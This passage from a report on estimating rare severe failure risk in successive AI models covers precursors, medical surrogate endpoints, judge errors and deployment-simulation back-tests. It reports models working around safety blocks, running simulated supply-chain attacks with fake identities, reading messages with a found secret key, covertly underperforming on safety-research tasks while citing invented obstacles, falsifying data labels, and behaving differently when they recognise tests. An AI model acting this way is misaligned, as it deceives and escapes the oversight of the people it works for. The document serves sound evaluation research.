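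The evaluator can save work by restarting B many times from points just after a precursor, much as splitting restarts from cases that have passed a severity level. About 50,000 restarts would then be enough. The starting points have to come from B, because restarting B from A's precursors shows how B continues misbehaviour that it might never have begun itself.

Published tests often contain too few severe failures to estimate how well milder behaviours predict them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, so their results can't be used to estimate how well any milder behaviour predicts it.

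A successful safety improvement can make this problem worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One test starts just after a second model has blocked a command as unsafe. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in how the blocking system was set up. These more serious attempts made up about 6% of all Sol's attempts. Astra made no attempts, so this share is undefined for Astra.

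OpenAI also had both models redo the last turn of 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. An automated monitor graded the severity of each result from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means misbehaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Severity 4 means behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 and Astra received 34. Neither model received any at severity 4.

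By the rule of three, the probability of severity 4 given severity 3 could be as high as about 4% for Sol and 9% for Astra. Astra's upper limit is higher only because it produced fewer flags. When a developer suppresses a precursor more effectively, evaluators have less evidence about what follows from it.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. Waiting for deaths in a trial can take years, so they often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a valid surrogate. *Informed decision‐making* explains that, under this definition, a test for no treatment effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for no effect on the true endpoint.

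Prentice turned this into conditions that researchers can check. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four:

- the treatment affects the true endpoint;
- the treatment affects the surrogate;
- the true endpoint depends on the surrogate;
- once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the true endpoint.

The last condition is the demanding one. In Prentice's notation,

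λ_T(t | S(t), Z) = λ_T(t | S(t)),

where λ_T is the rate at which the true endpoint occurs at time t, S(t) is the patient's surrogate history up to then, and Z is the treatment.

For AI models, the treatment is the change from A to B, the surrogate is the precursor, and the true endpoint is the severe failure. The condition then requires A and B to have the same probability of severe failure after a precursor, ℓ, and the same probability without one, v. If m_A and m_B are the two precursor rates,

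B's severe risk − A's severe risk = (m_B − m_A) × (ℓ − v).

So if severe failures are more likely after a precursor than without one, the model with fewer precursors is always safer. The earlier example does not meet the condition because B's link is 20 times A's.

The model with fewer precursors can still be the worse one, even when precursors and severe failures go together within each model. This happens in the example, where every severe failure follows a precursor in both models. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* calls the medical version the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment still makes the outcome worse.

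The best-known case involves drugs for abnormal heart rhythms. Patients with these rhythms were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drugs were approved because they suppressed the rhythms. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing irregular beats after a heart attack would reduce deaths. It ran from 1986 to 1989 with more than 1,700 patients, and the tested drugs increased mortality.

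A drug can do this if it affects survival by a route that the surrogate doesn't capture. A common cause can also mislead researchers. If damaged heart muscle causes both irregular beats and deaths, suppressing the beats doesn't repair the damage. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that Prentice's conditions don't account for such common causes, so a surrogate can meet them even if the treatment doesn't act through it.

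A surrogate may also be valid for one treatment and fail for another. Similarly, evidence that the link between milder and severe behaviours was stable across two past versions of an AI model doesn't guarantee that it will stay stable in the next update, especially if the developer has changed how it trains the model.

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. It also describes another approach, principal stratification, which requires that a treatment change the outcome only if it also changes the surrogate. An AI update that made the model better at carrying out attacks without changing the precursor rate would violate this requirement.

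### Heinrich's accident triangle

Industrial safety has a similar dispute over fixed ratios. Herbert William Heinrich reported in a 1931 book that for every workplace accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. His followers concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce major ones proportionally. Critics have disputed both the ratios and the practice of concentrating only on minor injuries.

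Even if Heinrich's ratio was right on average, a particular safety measure might change it. Suppose a building site has 29 minor injuries for every major one, the minor ones are mostly cut hands, and the major ones are falls from scaffolding. Issuing gloves could prevent most of the minor injuries but none of the falls. The ratio would also be different at a site with no scaffolding.

### Successive models with both measures

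OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, have measured milder and more severe behaviour in three successive OpenAI models. The arrows in this table point from the older model to the newer one.

| Models | Milder behaviour | More severe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | Flags at severity 1 or 2: 19.46% → 13.62% | Flags at severity 3: 0.135% → 0.063% |
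| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | Working around a warning: 64% → 19% | Completing a simulated supply-chain attack: 6.3% → 29.2% |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating in cybersecurity tests: 11.4% → 12.6% | Completing a simulated supply-chain attack: 0% → 6.3% |

The severity flags give the cleanest comparison because both measures come from the same tasks. From Sol to Astra, mild flags fell by 30% and severe flags by 53%, so the milder behaviour predicted the direction of the change but understated the improvement. Sol had one severe flag for every 145 mild ones, and Astra had one for every 217. If Astra had kept Sol's ratio, as a fixed-ratio method of the kind Heinrich proposed would assume, it would have had 51 severe flags instead of 34. The difference between the two ratios is borderline significant, with a 95% interval of about 0.44 to 1.00 for Astra's severe-to-mild ratio divided by Sol's.

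The monitor may also have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. It judged the models by their chains of thought, the reasoning they write before acting, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor caught all of Sol's severe cases but only half of Astra's, the true counts would be 73 for Sol and 68 for Astra.

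The other two rows combine tests with different tasks, so dividing one rate by the other wouldn't show how well the mild behaviour predicts the severe one. They do show that a mild measure and a severe one can rank the same two models differently.

In the supply-chain test, AISI gave each model a difficult cybersecurity challenge in a simulated environment where the model seemed to have internet access. A supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use, was outside the task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the rates are for the models without that protection.

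OpenAI tested a similar temptation and got the opposite ranking. It planted a second, easier target in the infrastructure around some very hard hacking problems, and attacking that target would be cheating. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. An evaluator who used attacks on the planted target as a precursor for supply-chain attacks would have expected Astra to do better than Sol in AISI's test, but Astra did several times worse.

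Some behaviour that seemed reassuring was also misleading. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, and Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The mild measure, the cheating rate, barely changed from GPT-5.5 to Sol. The Decoder reported the cheating rates, including 67 of 475 runs for the older GPT-5.4. If AISI ran the other two models about as often, the difference between 11.4% and 12.6% could easily be due to chance. The rise in supply-chain attacks from zero is also less certain than it looks, because GPT-5.5's zero came from a smaller set of tests, as Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* points out.

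Anthropic's models are a looser example. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest cheating rate of the five models in that study, at 7.8%. In a later evaluation, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. AISI attributed 17 of the 19 actions to a later model, Mythos 5, and the other two to Sol. These counts of actions don't give a severe failure rate per run for either model. But they show that a low cheating rate in one version can be a poor guide to how a later version behaves.

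The ratio of mild to severe behaviour also depends on the instructions. OpenAI earlier published AISI figures with an overall rate lower than 29.2%. In those figures, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. An evaluator who measured the ratio under one set of instructions and applied it to the other could be wrong by a factor of 30.

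### Training against the precursor

A developer who finds a precursor will usually train the next model to avoid it. This can raise the share of precursors that lead to severe failures without making any remaining precursor more dangerous. Suppose that model A produces 1,000 precursors per million responses. 900 are exaggerations that never lead to anything worse. The other 100 are attempts to hide a mistake, and one in 1,000 of these attempts ends in a severe failure. Overall, one precursor in 10,000 leads to a severe failure.

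If training removes only the exaggerations, the precursor rate falls tenfold and the link rises tenfold, so the severe risk stays at one in 10 million. If the newer model is also twice as likely to turn a hidden mistake into a severe failure, the link rises to 1 in 500 and the risk doubles, as in the first example. Removing harmless cases and making a fairly modest change to the rest can therefore change the link twentyfold.

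The severity flags are slight evidence that the mix of precursors can change. Astra had fewer mild flags overall, but OpenAI found that it was flagged more often for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. In one of its severity-3 cases, Astra found a service's secret key while investigating duplicate notifications and used it to read Slack messages. An evaluator who counts only total flags would miss an increase in a behaviour that can lead directly to such failures.

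Training can also replace a visible precursor with something harder to see. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI researchers who noticed Astra adding unnecessary prerequisites, abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of hidden grading items when the task was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work. In most sessions where researchers noticed the problem, Astra's chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors didn't flag it. According to thezvi, Sol had not shown this behaviour.

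The motive is disputed. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, sees no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks Astra may find the tasks suspicious but be reluctant to refuse openly. He still considers this an example of misalignment becoming harder to detect as developers reduce its visible forms. If he is right, counting open refusals would make Astra look more cooperative than it is. But no one has shown that training against refusals caused the change.

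There is also evidence that Astra's visible improvements generalize at least somewhat beyond the exact behaviours in training. OpenAI built the tests of blocked commands and warnings after Astra finished training. It also says it didn't create training environments specifically to reproduce the planted-target test, although it penalized cheating and unauthorized actions on other tasks.

### Greater capability

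A severe failure often requires the model to succeed at something difficult, such as breaking into a protected network. The link is then a product of two probabilities:

precursor link = P(severe attempt | precursor) × P(success | severe attempt).

Training for good behaviour mainly affects whether the model makes an attempt, while training for capability affects whether the attempt succeeds. The success rate can change abruptly between versions.

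Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes such a change. AISI built a simulated company network with three separate domains and told each model to gain administrative control of the research domain. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while Sol failed every time.

Suppose that Sol attempts such a break-in on its own initiative once in 10,000 tasks and succeeds in one in 1,000 attempts. It then breaks in once in 10 million tasks. If a newer model makes the attempt 100 times less often but always succeeds, it breaks in once in a million tasks, which is ten times as often as Sol.

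The real effect is probably smaller than the test results suggest. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and an error in its router gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI also told the models to break in, so the results measure the chance of success and don't show how often a model would try without being asked.

Greater capability can raise the risk even when two models behave equally well. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, though it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's network took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra. If defenders could stop any intrusion after 24 hours, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs would have finished in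 time, compared with at most half of GPT-6 Astra's.

Greater capability can also weaken the link between milder and severe behaviours. A model that can solve a task properly has less need to cheat, and one that can predict the consequences of a command may stop before doing serious damage. In the planted-target test, Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in only 1.3% of runs, so legitimate solutions can explain very little of its improvement there.

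### Recognising tests

A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of test cases and never misbehaves in those, then

measured precursor rate = (1 − r) × precursor rate in use.

Suppose B would produce as many precursors as A in real use, 1 in 1,000, but recognises 90% of the tests and produces none in those. The evaluator will measure 1 in 10,000. If the true link between precursors and severe failures is the same in both models, so is the severe risk, but the evaluator will report that B's is ten times lower. The ratio of severe failures in use to precursors in testing is therefore ten times higher for B than for A.

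In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI removed every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. Astra could also have recognised tests without showing it in its chain of thought. For this to explain the whole difference between Astra's 34 flags and Sol's 73, Astra would have had to recognise more than half of the tasks, assuming those tasks were as risky as the others. A smaller share would be enough if it mainly recognised the risky ones.

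Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found a much larger fall. In a simulated research task, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000, about 210 times less often. Across Apollo's tests, Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. If this awareness stopped Astra from falsifying labels in half of the runs, its rate would only halve. Awareness would have to prevent more than 99% of the falsifications to explain the whole fall. Apollo nevertheless concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour provided little evidence about its alignment either way, given this awareness and the short testing period.

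These calculations count only the awareness that a model puts into words. Financial Express reports that when OpenAI instructed models to modify their reasoning in chains of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. A chain of thought that doesn't mention being tested is therefore weaker evidence of unawareness for Astra than for the older models, though these figures don't show that Astra hides its recognition of tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of awareness, according to the OpenAI report that thezvi quotes.

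Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly identified flaws in it. If it attacked only because it believed that no real people would be harmed, the 29.2% figure overstates the danger. But a model can be wrong about whether its environment is simulated. OpenAI notes that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope.

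If Astra recognises a test, it could therefore avoid mild misbehaviour because it expects a grader, but attempt severe misbehaviour because it expects no consequences. This would distort the two measures in opposite directions, and the link between them would appear to rise even if nothing had changed in real use. More realistic tests, such as replayed conversations, reduce this problem, and the next section describes how evaluators check these tests.

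### When milder behaviours are informative

Despite these problems, we have good reason to expect mild and severe behaviour to be correlated in many cases, because the same flaw can cause both. A model that tends to put finishing a task ahead of respecting limits may exaggerate its results on one occasion and bypass a security control on another. OpenAI gives a similar reason for tracking deception, which it considers a plausible proxy for a model's general tendency to put completing tasks ahead of safety.

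Training experiments support the idea of shared causes. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment Forecasting* that training a model on data with a narrow flaw can sometimes make it misbehave much more broadly. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) tracked models of three sizes as training on flawed data made them misaligned and further training corrected them. Average scores for harmful answers, stated intentions and the models' assessments of their own harmfulness rose and fell together.

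That result supports using a mild measure to track the direction of a change, but it is weaker evidence for a constant relationship between the mild measure and severe behaviour. The scores were averages, not rates of rare failures, and the relationship varied with model size. The two smaller versions rated themselves as less harmful than the largest did, and they didn't fully recover after the corrective training. Evaluators comparing models of different sizes therefore have particular reason to doubt that a relationship found in one model holds in another.

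Several behaviours also improved together in OpenAI's simulated workplace tests. When the models weren't given the instructions that tell a deployed agent when to ask for approval, unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% of the relevant tests with Sol to 6.8% with Astra. Destructive actions fell from 2.9% to none, and actions that weakened security from 8.1% to none. All seven categories of misbehaviour became less common. But the tests were deliberately difficult and measured fairly common outcomes, so they provide little evidence about failures that occur once in millions of tasks.

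An evaluator can also look for shared causes in the training data. Chen and colleagues had a language model read a dataset and rate how strongly and broadly the data would push a model towards misbehaviour. They combined this rating with how common each failure usually was and how prone the target model already was to it. The resulting forecasts were better than those of a simple forecaster that could see how weaker models behaved after training on the same data. This suggests an evaluator should check what changed in training before applying an older model's link between milder and severe behaviours to a newer model.

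The main advantage of a precursor is that it gives a larger sample. In the coding tasks, the relative standard error is about 1.5% for the ratio of the two models' mild flags and about 21% for the ratio of their severe flags. But using the mild flags to estimate the severe ratio adds uncertainty about how much the link between mild and severe behaviour differs between the models. Unless the evaluator knows that difference to within about 21%, the few dozen severe flags give a more precise estimate.

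Precursors are more useful when severe failures are scarcer. If one model produces one severe failure and the other produces two, the risk ratio is uncertain by a factor of more than three in either direction. A large precursor count then gives a better estimate, provided the evaluator has good evidence that the link between precursors and severe failures differs by less than a factor of two between the models. If neither model produces a severe failure, any estimate of the risk ratio depends on an assumption about that link in each model.

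The choice of precursor matters too, and the best precursors are steps that the severe failure requires. An agent can't plant malicious code in an outside project without first contacting it, so counting unauthorized contacts would cover every attack of this kind. Fewer things can also change between such a step and the failure. But precursors close to the severe failure are rarer. A million responses would contain about 100 examples of a precursor that occurs once in 10,000 responses, and only about one of a precursor that occurs once in a million.

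## How can the comparison be tested before it is trusted?

An evaluator can test most parts of a comparison in advance, using failures that are common enough to count or whose rate is already known. Each test can expose only some kinds of error. Testing starts with the judge, because the other tests rely on it to count failures.

### Checking the judge

A judge's false alarms can make two models look almost alike and increase the number of responses needed to tell them apart. Suppose A truly fails once in 100,000 responses and B once in a million, and the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000. It will flag about 110 responses per million from A and 101 from B. By the sample-size formula given earlier, the evaluator would need about 20 million responses per model to detect this difference, compared with about 1.1 million if the judge made no mistakes.

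*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting the judge's raw rate for its known errors and giving a confidence interval. For failures, the standard correction is

corrected rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

People have to label a sample of responses to measure the judge's two error rates. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that measuring these rates on one model and using them for both can reverse a ranking. If the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless response per 10,000 from A but 1.1 from B, it will flag 111 responses per million from B. Correcting both models with A's false positive rate then gives 10 failures per million for A and 11 for B, so B looks slightly worse even though it is safer.

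Fiedler found a reversed ranking in real data when AI judges graded two small models' answers to exam questions. A judge's quality can be measured as its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On maths questions, one judge scored 0.64 on Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.67 on Qwen 2.5 7B's. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.18 and 0.53, and assuming the same error rates for both models could put the wrong one ahead with high apparent confidence. The outcomes in these tests were common. When failures are rare, a much smaller difference in the judge's error rates between models can reverse the ranking.

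Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each model. But people would have to label about 100 million harmless responses to measure a false positive rate of one in 10,000 to within 1%. Having them read every flagged response takes far less work. With a million responses from each model, they would read 211 and find 11 real failures. This removes the false positives but doesn't reveal the failures that the judge missed. To estimate how many it missed, the evaluator can give the judge known failures from each model and compare the shares it catches.

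### Giving both searches equal effort

Evaluators have usually had longer to search the older model, A, for failures. Suppose A and B each have many equally common ways of failing, and each search run has a 50% chance of finding any given one. After five runs on A and one on B, the evaluator will have found about 97% of A's failures and 50% of B's. If the models are equally risky, the estimated ratio of B's risk to A's will be about 0.52.

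Chouldechova and colleagues compare this kind of mistake to judging two medical treatments by the three-year survival rate for one and the two-year rate for the other. A larger trial wouldn't make that comparison valid. They also distinguish attacks developed directly on the tested model from attacks developed on another model and transferred. If the prompts were written to defeat A, then A faces a direct attack while B faces only a transferred one.

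The evaluator should therefore give both searches the same number of queries, responses per query and hours of human work. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal coverage, because one model may be harder to search. To check for this, the evaluator can extend both searches and see whether the estimates keep rising. If doubling the budget raises A's estimate by 2% and B's by 40%, the search of B is probably far from complete. If neither estimate rises, both searches may still be missing the same kind of failure.

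### Counting at a shallower level

Next, the evaluator can try the method on a milder failure that both models produce often enough to count. Suppose that in 200,000 direct responses from each model, A gives partial instructions for making a poison 200 times and B 100 times, so the ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.5. If the method gives 0.9, its errors for the two models don't cancel. The directly counted ratio has a relative standard error of 12%, so this test can detect a difference of about a quarter or more between the method's errors for the two models, but not a much smaller one.

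A method can pass this test and still fail at lower probabilities. Parulekar and Liu tuned their splitting method on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and the same design worked best for all three model sizes. They then used that design on tokens with probabilities as low as one in a billion. On hexadecimal text, its average loss was nearly eight times higher for the two-layer model than for the one-layer model.

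Running the test at two failure rates can give some warning of this. Suppose the method finds 1.1 times as large a share of B's failures as of A's at a rate of one in 1,000, and 1.4 times as large a share at one in 10,000. The evaluator should then expect a bigger imbalance at one in a million.

### Cross-scoring known failures

An evaluator with access to output probabilities can also calculate how likely each model's known failures are under the other model's proposal. In the earlier poison example, a single recipe story in a sample of 1,000 from A's proposal would raise B's estimate from 1 in a million to about 5,000 in a million.

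If a user or tester has already found a story, the evaluator can expose the under-coverage by computing that story's weight, without waiting for the proposal to produce one. Dividing a known failure's weight by the sample size gives the amount it would add to the estimate. If any one failure would add more than the estimate itself, the estimate is unreliable. With the pooled proposals, a story would add only 0.2 in a million to an estimate of 51 in a million.

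The evaluator should score B's failures under A's proposal and A's failures under B's. An evaluator who has only a text interface can instead send each model the queries that made the other fail. Cross-scoring can't reveal a failure that nobody has found.

### Planting failures

The evaluator can plant failures of known rate to find out how much a search misses. They train a copy of each model to fail whenever a query contains a certain phrase, then put that phrase into one in a million queries in the reference distribution. The planted failure's rate is then known without counting failures. The people who run the search shouldn't know the phrase.

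One planted failure gives little information, and even ten per model may not be enough to show whether the search works less well on one model. Suppose it finds nine of A's ten and five of B's. If it were equally good on both, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 14% of the time. Planted failures may also be easier to find than natural ones, and they only include kinds of failure the evaluator has thought of.

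A test that takes less work is to compare the older model, A, with itself. The evaluator runs the whole procedure twice on A, treating the second run as if it came from a new model, and checks that the risk ratio is close to 1. This can expose a change in the judge or the output settings between runs, but not errors caused by B behaving differently from A.

### Tipping-point analysis

Some assumptions can't be tested before release, but the evaluator can use a tipping-point analysis to calculate how wrong they would have to be to reverse the ranking. If precursors are a tenth as common in model B as in model A, and severe failures occur only after precursors, then B is riskier only if its precursors are more than ten times as likely as A's to lead to a severe failure. More generally, if the estimated ratio of B's risk to A's is R, and R is below 1, the ranking reverses only if the method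 underestimates B's rate relative to A's by more than a factor of 1/R.

Several smaller errors can together reverse the comparison because they multiply. If B's link is three times A's and the judge catches 3.5 times as large a share of A's precursors as of B's, the combined factor is 10.5. That is enough to cancel a tenfold fall in the precursor count.

Past updates can help show whether a change of that size is plausible. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the number of severe flags per mild flag fell by about a third, so a tenfold rise would be a sharp break from the past. But a tenfold rise is much more plausible for a severe failure that requires a difficult break-in, because Astra succeeded in AISI's break-in test and Sol never did.

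With fitted tails, the evaluator can calculate how much B's slope would have to change for the curves to cross, and compare that change with the slope's uncertainty. In both cases, the analysis gives a threshold, but the evaluator still has to judge whether the true value lies beyond it.

### A back-test on successive GPT-5 models

An evaluator can also back-test a method by applying it to past updates whose outcomes are known. Williams and colleagues did this with Deployment Simulation, which replays old conversations with a new model. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. To simulate GPT-5.4, they used conversations from GPT-5.2.

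An automated audit looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in the simulated replies. Graders based on GPT-5 then measured 20 known kinds, including hate, sexual content, invented facts and lying about tool use. After release, the same graders measured these behaviours in real conversations.

Williams and colleagues registered predictions for GPT-5.4 before its release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new predictions before looking at the real results. The tests on earlier models were retrospective.

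OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the predictions, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. The paper's figures for GPT-5.4 are consistent with this. They give a median error of 1.47 over the 20 categories, with 15 predictions within a factor of two. The largest error was the 21-fold underestimate mentioned earlier, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

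For nine categories of disallowed content, Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. This table shows how often, across three updates, each method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common.

| Real change in the rate | Deployment Simulation | Difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
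| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The simulation predicted large changes much better than small ones, for which it did little better than chance. The difficult prompts did little better than chance even for large changes, which is another reason not to rank two models by replaying old failures.

The paper lists simulated rates for both models in each pair, so we can check how far the errors cancel in the risk ratio. Over these 27 comparisons, the median error was a factor of about 1.55 for the newer model's rate and 1.4 for the ratio, so taking the ratio helped only slightly. The examples below show why, with rates per 100,000 replies.

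| Behaviour and update | Simulated rates | Real rates | Simulated ratio | Real ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 27.9 → 21.3 | 31.0 → 23.6 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Harassment, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 37.6 → 36.5 | 56.0 → 63.4 | 0.97 | 1.13 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 14.8 → 6.2 | 19.7 → 24.9 | 0.42 | 1.26 |

For non-violent wrongdoing, the errors in the two models' simulated rates cancelled almost perfectly. For harassment, they mostly cancelled, but the real ratio was so close to 1 that the simulated ratio still fell on the wrong side of it. For violent wrongdoing, the simulation underestimated the rate by a factor of 1.3 for GPT-5.1 and 4 for GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2 looked less than half as likely to misbehave as GPT-5.1 when it was 26% more likely.

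Williams and colleagues also tested a much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Deployment Simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but not overall. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

### Where the simulation's errors came from

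To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations matched the real ones, any systematic difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation itself. This difference was the main source of the largest errors, and without it the largest would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect it arose mainly because they sampled replies through different software from the deployed product, a problem they have since fixed.

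The other source was the difference between old and new conversations. For a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. Comparing A's rate in December with B's in March may therefore mostly measure a change in what users asked. Running both models on the same conversations avoids this.

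When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% versus 5.4%). It correctly labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests.

Agents are harder to simulate because their results depend on files and services that may have changed. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate the agent's tool responses. A third model was shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original session, the code, and records of past tool responses.

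These results leave two important gaps for tail risks. The same graders measured the simulated and the real replies, so the back-test could look accurate even if the graders missed most of a certain kind of failure in both. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The threshold for discovering new kinds of misbehaviour was higher, at about one in 35,000, because the researchers assumed their audit would reliably notice a behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations.

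The real rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about one in 310 to one in 45,000, so the back-test doesn't show how well importance sampling or curve fitting works at one in a million. Williams and colleagues suggest a future version could oversample risky conversations and correct for it.

### Repeating the test with public conversations

Outside evaluators can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies in about 100,000 of these conversations. They compared the rates of 19 behaviours in these replies with the models' real rates.

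In 95% of cases, the WildChat rate was within a factor of 11 of the real one. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models on each behaviour, once by WildChat rate and once by real rate. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In a similar test on three models, Williams and colleagues used WildChat to identify the better of two models and were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable to settle a close comparison.

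For the six behaviours most connected to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. WildChat is mostly short chats, so it has few situations that would prompt these behaviours.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four developers, with an OpenAI model as the judge. Replacing the judge with another OpenAI model, o3, reversed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs. But both judges could favour OpenAI's models in the same way, a risk that Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge for their original judge. A stronger test would use a judge from another developer and have people check a sample of its decisions.

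### Choosing a method by the cost of its errors

After a back-test, the evaluator needs to decide which errors matter most. Parulekar and Liu designed the Shifted-Power Bregman loss for scoring estimates of rare probabilities. If the true probability is q and the estimate is p, the loss is

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from t = q to t = p.

The loss is zero when the estimate is exact. The small constant ε keeps it finite when the estimate is zero, which happens often when a search finds no failures. The number α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by q^(α−2), so that a tenfold error receives about the same penalty whether the true probability is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. An optional further weight increases the penalty for errors on the rarest events.

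This table gives the weighted loss for a tenfold error, ignoring the tiny effect of ε.

| α | Ten times too high | Ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 40.5 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest setting α to 1.5 for a neutral comparison of methods, about 2 for monitoring a product, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. With α = 2 and no ε, the loss is the one Wu and Hilton used.

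The choice of α can determine which method looks best. This table gives the average losses of Parulekar and Liu's splitting method and Wu and Hilton's older activation method.

| Model | Splitting, α = 1.5 | Older method, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 2 | Older method, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 17 | 67 | 670 | 8 |
| Two layers | 51 | 54 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| Four layers | 28 | 47 | 4,547 | 857 |

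When underestimates were penalized more heavily, the older method had the lower loss in every model because it tends to overestimate. Splitting's advantage at α = 1.5 was less consistent after Parulekar and Liu removed the events with the least reliable reference probabilities. The reference probability for a one-in-a-billion event was based on only about four occurrences.

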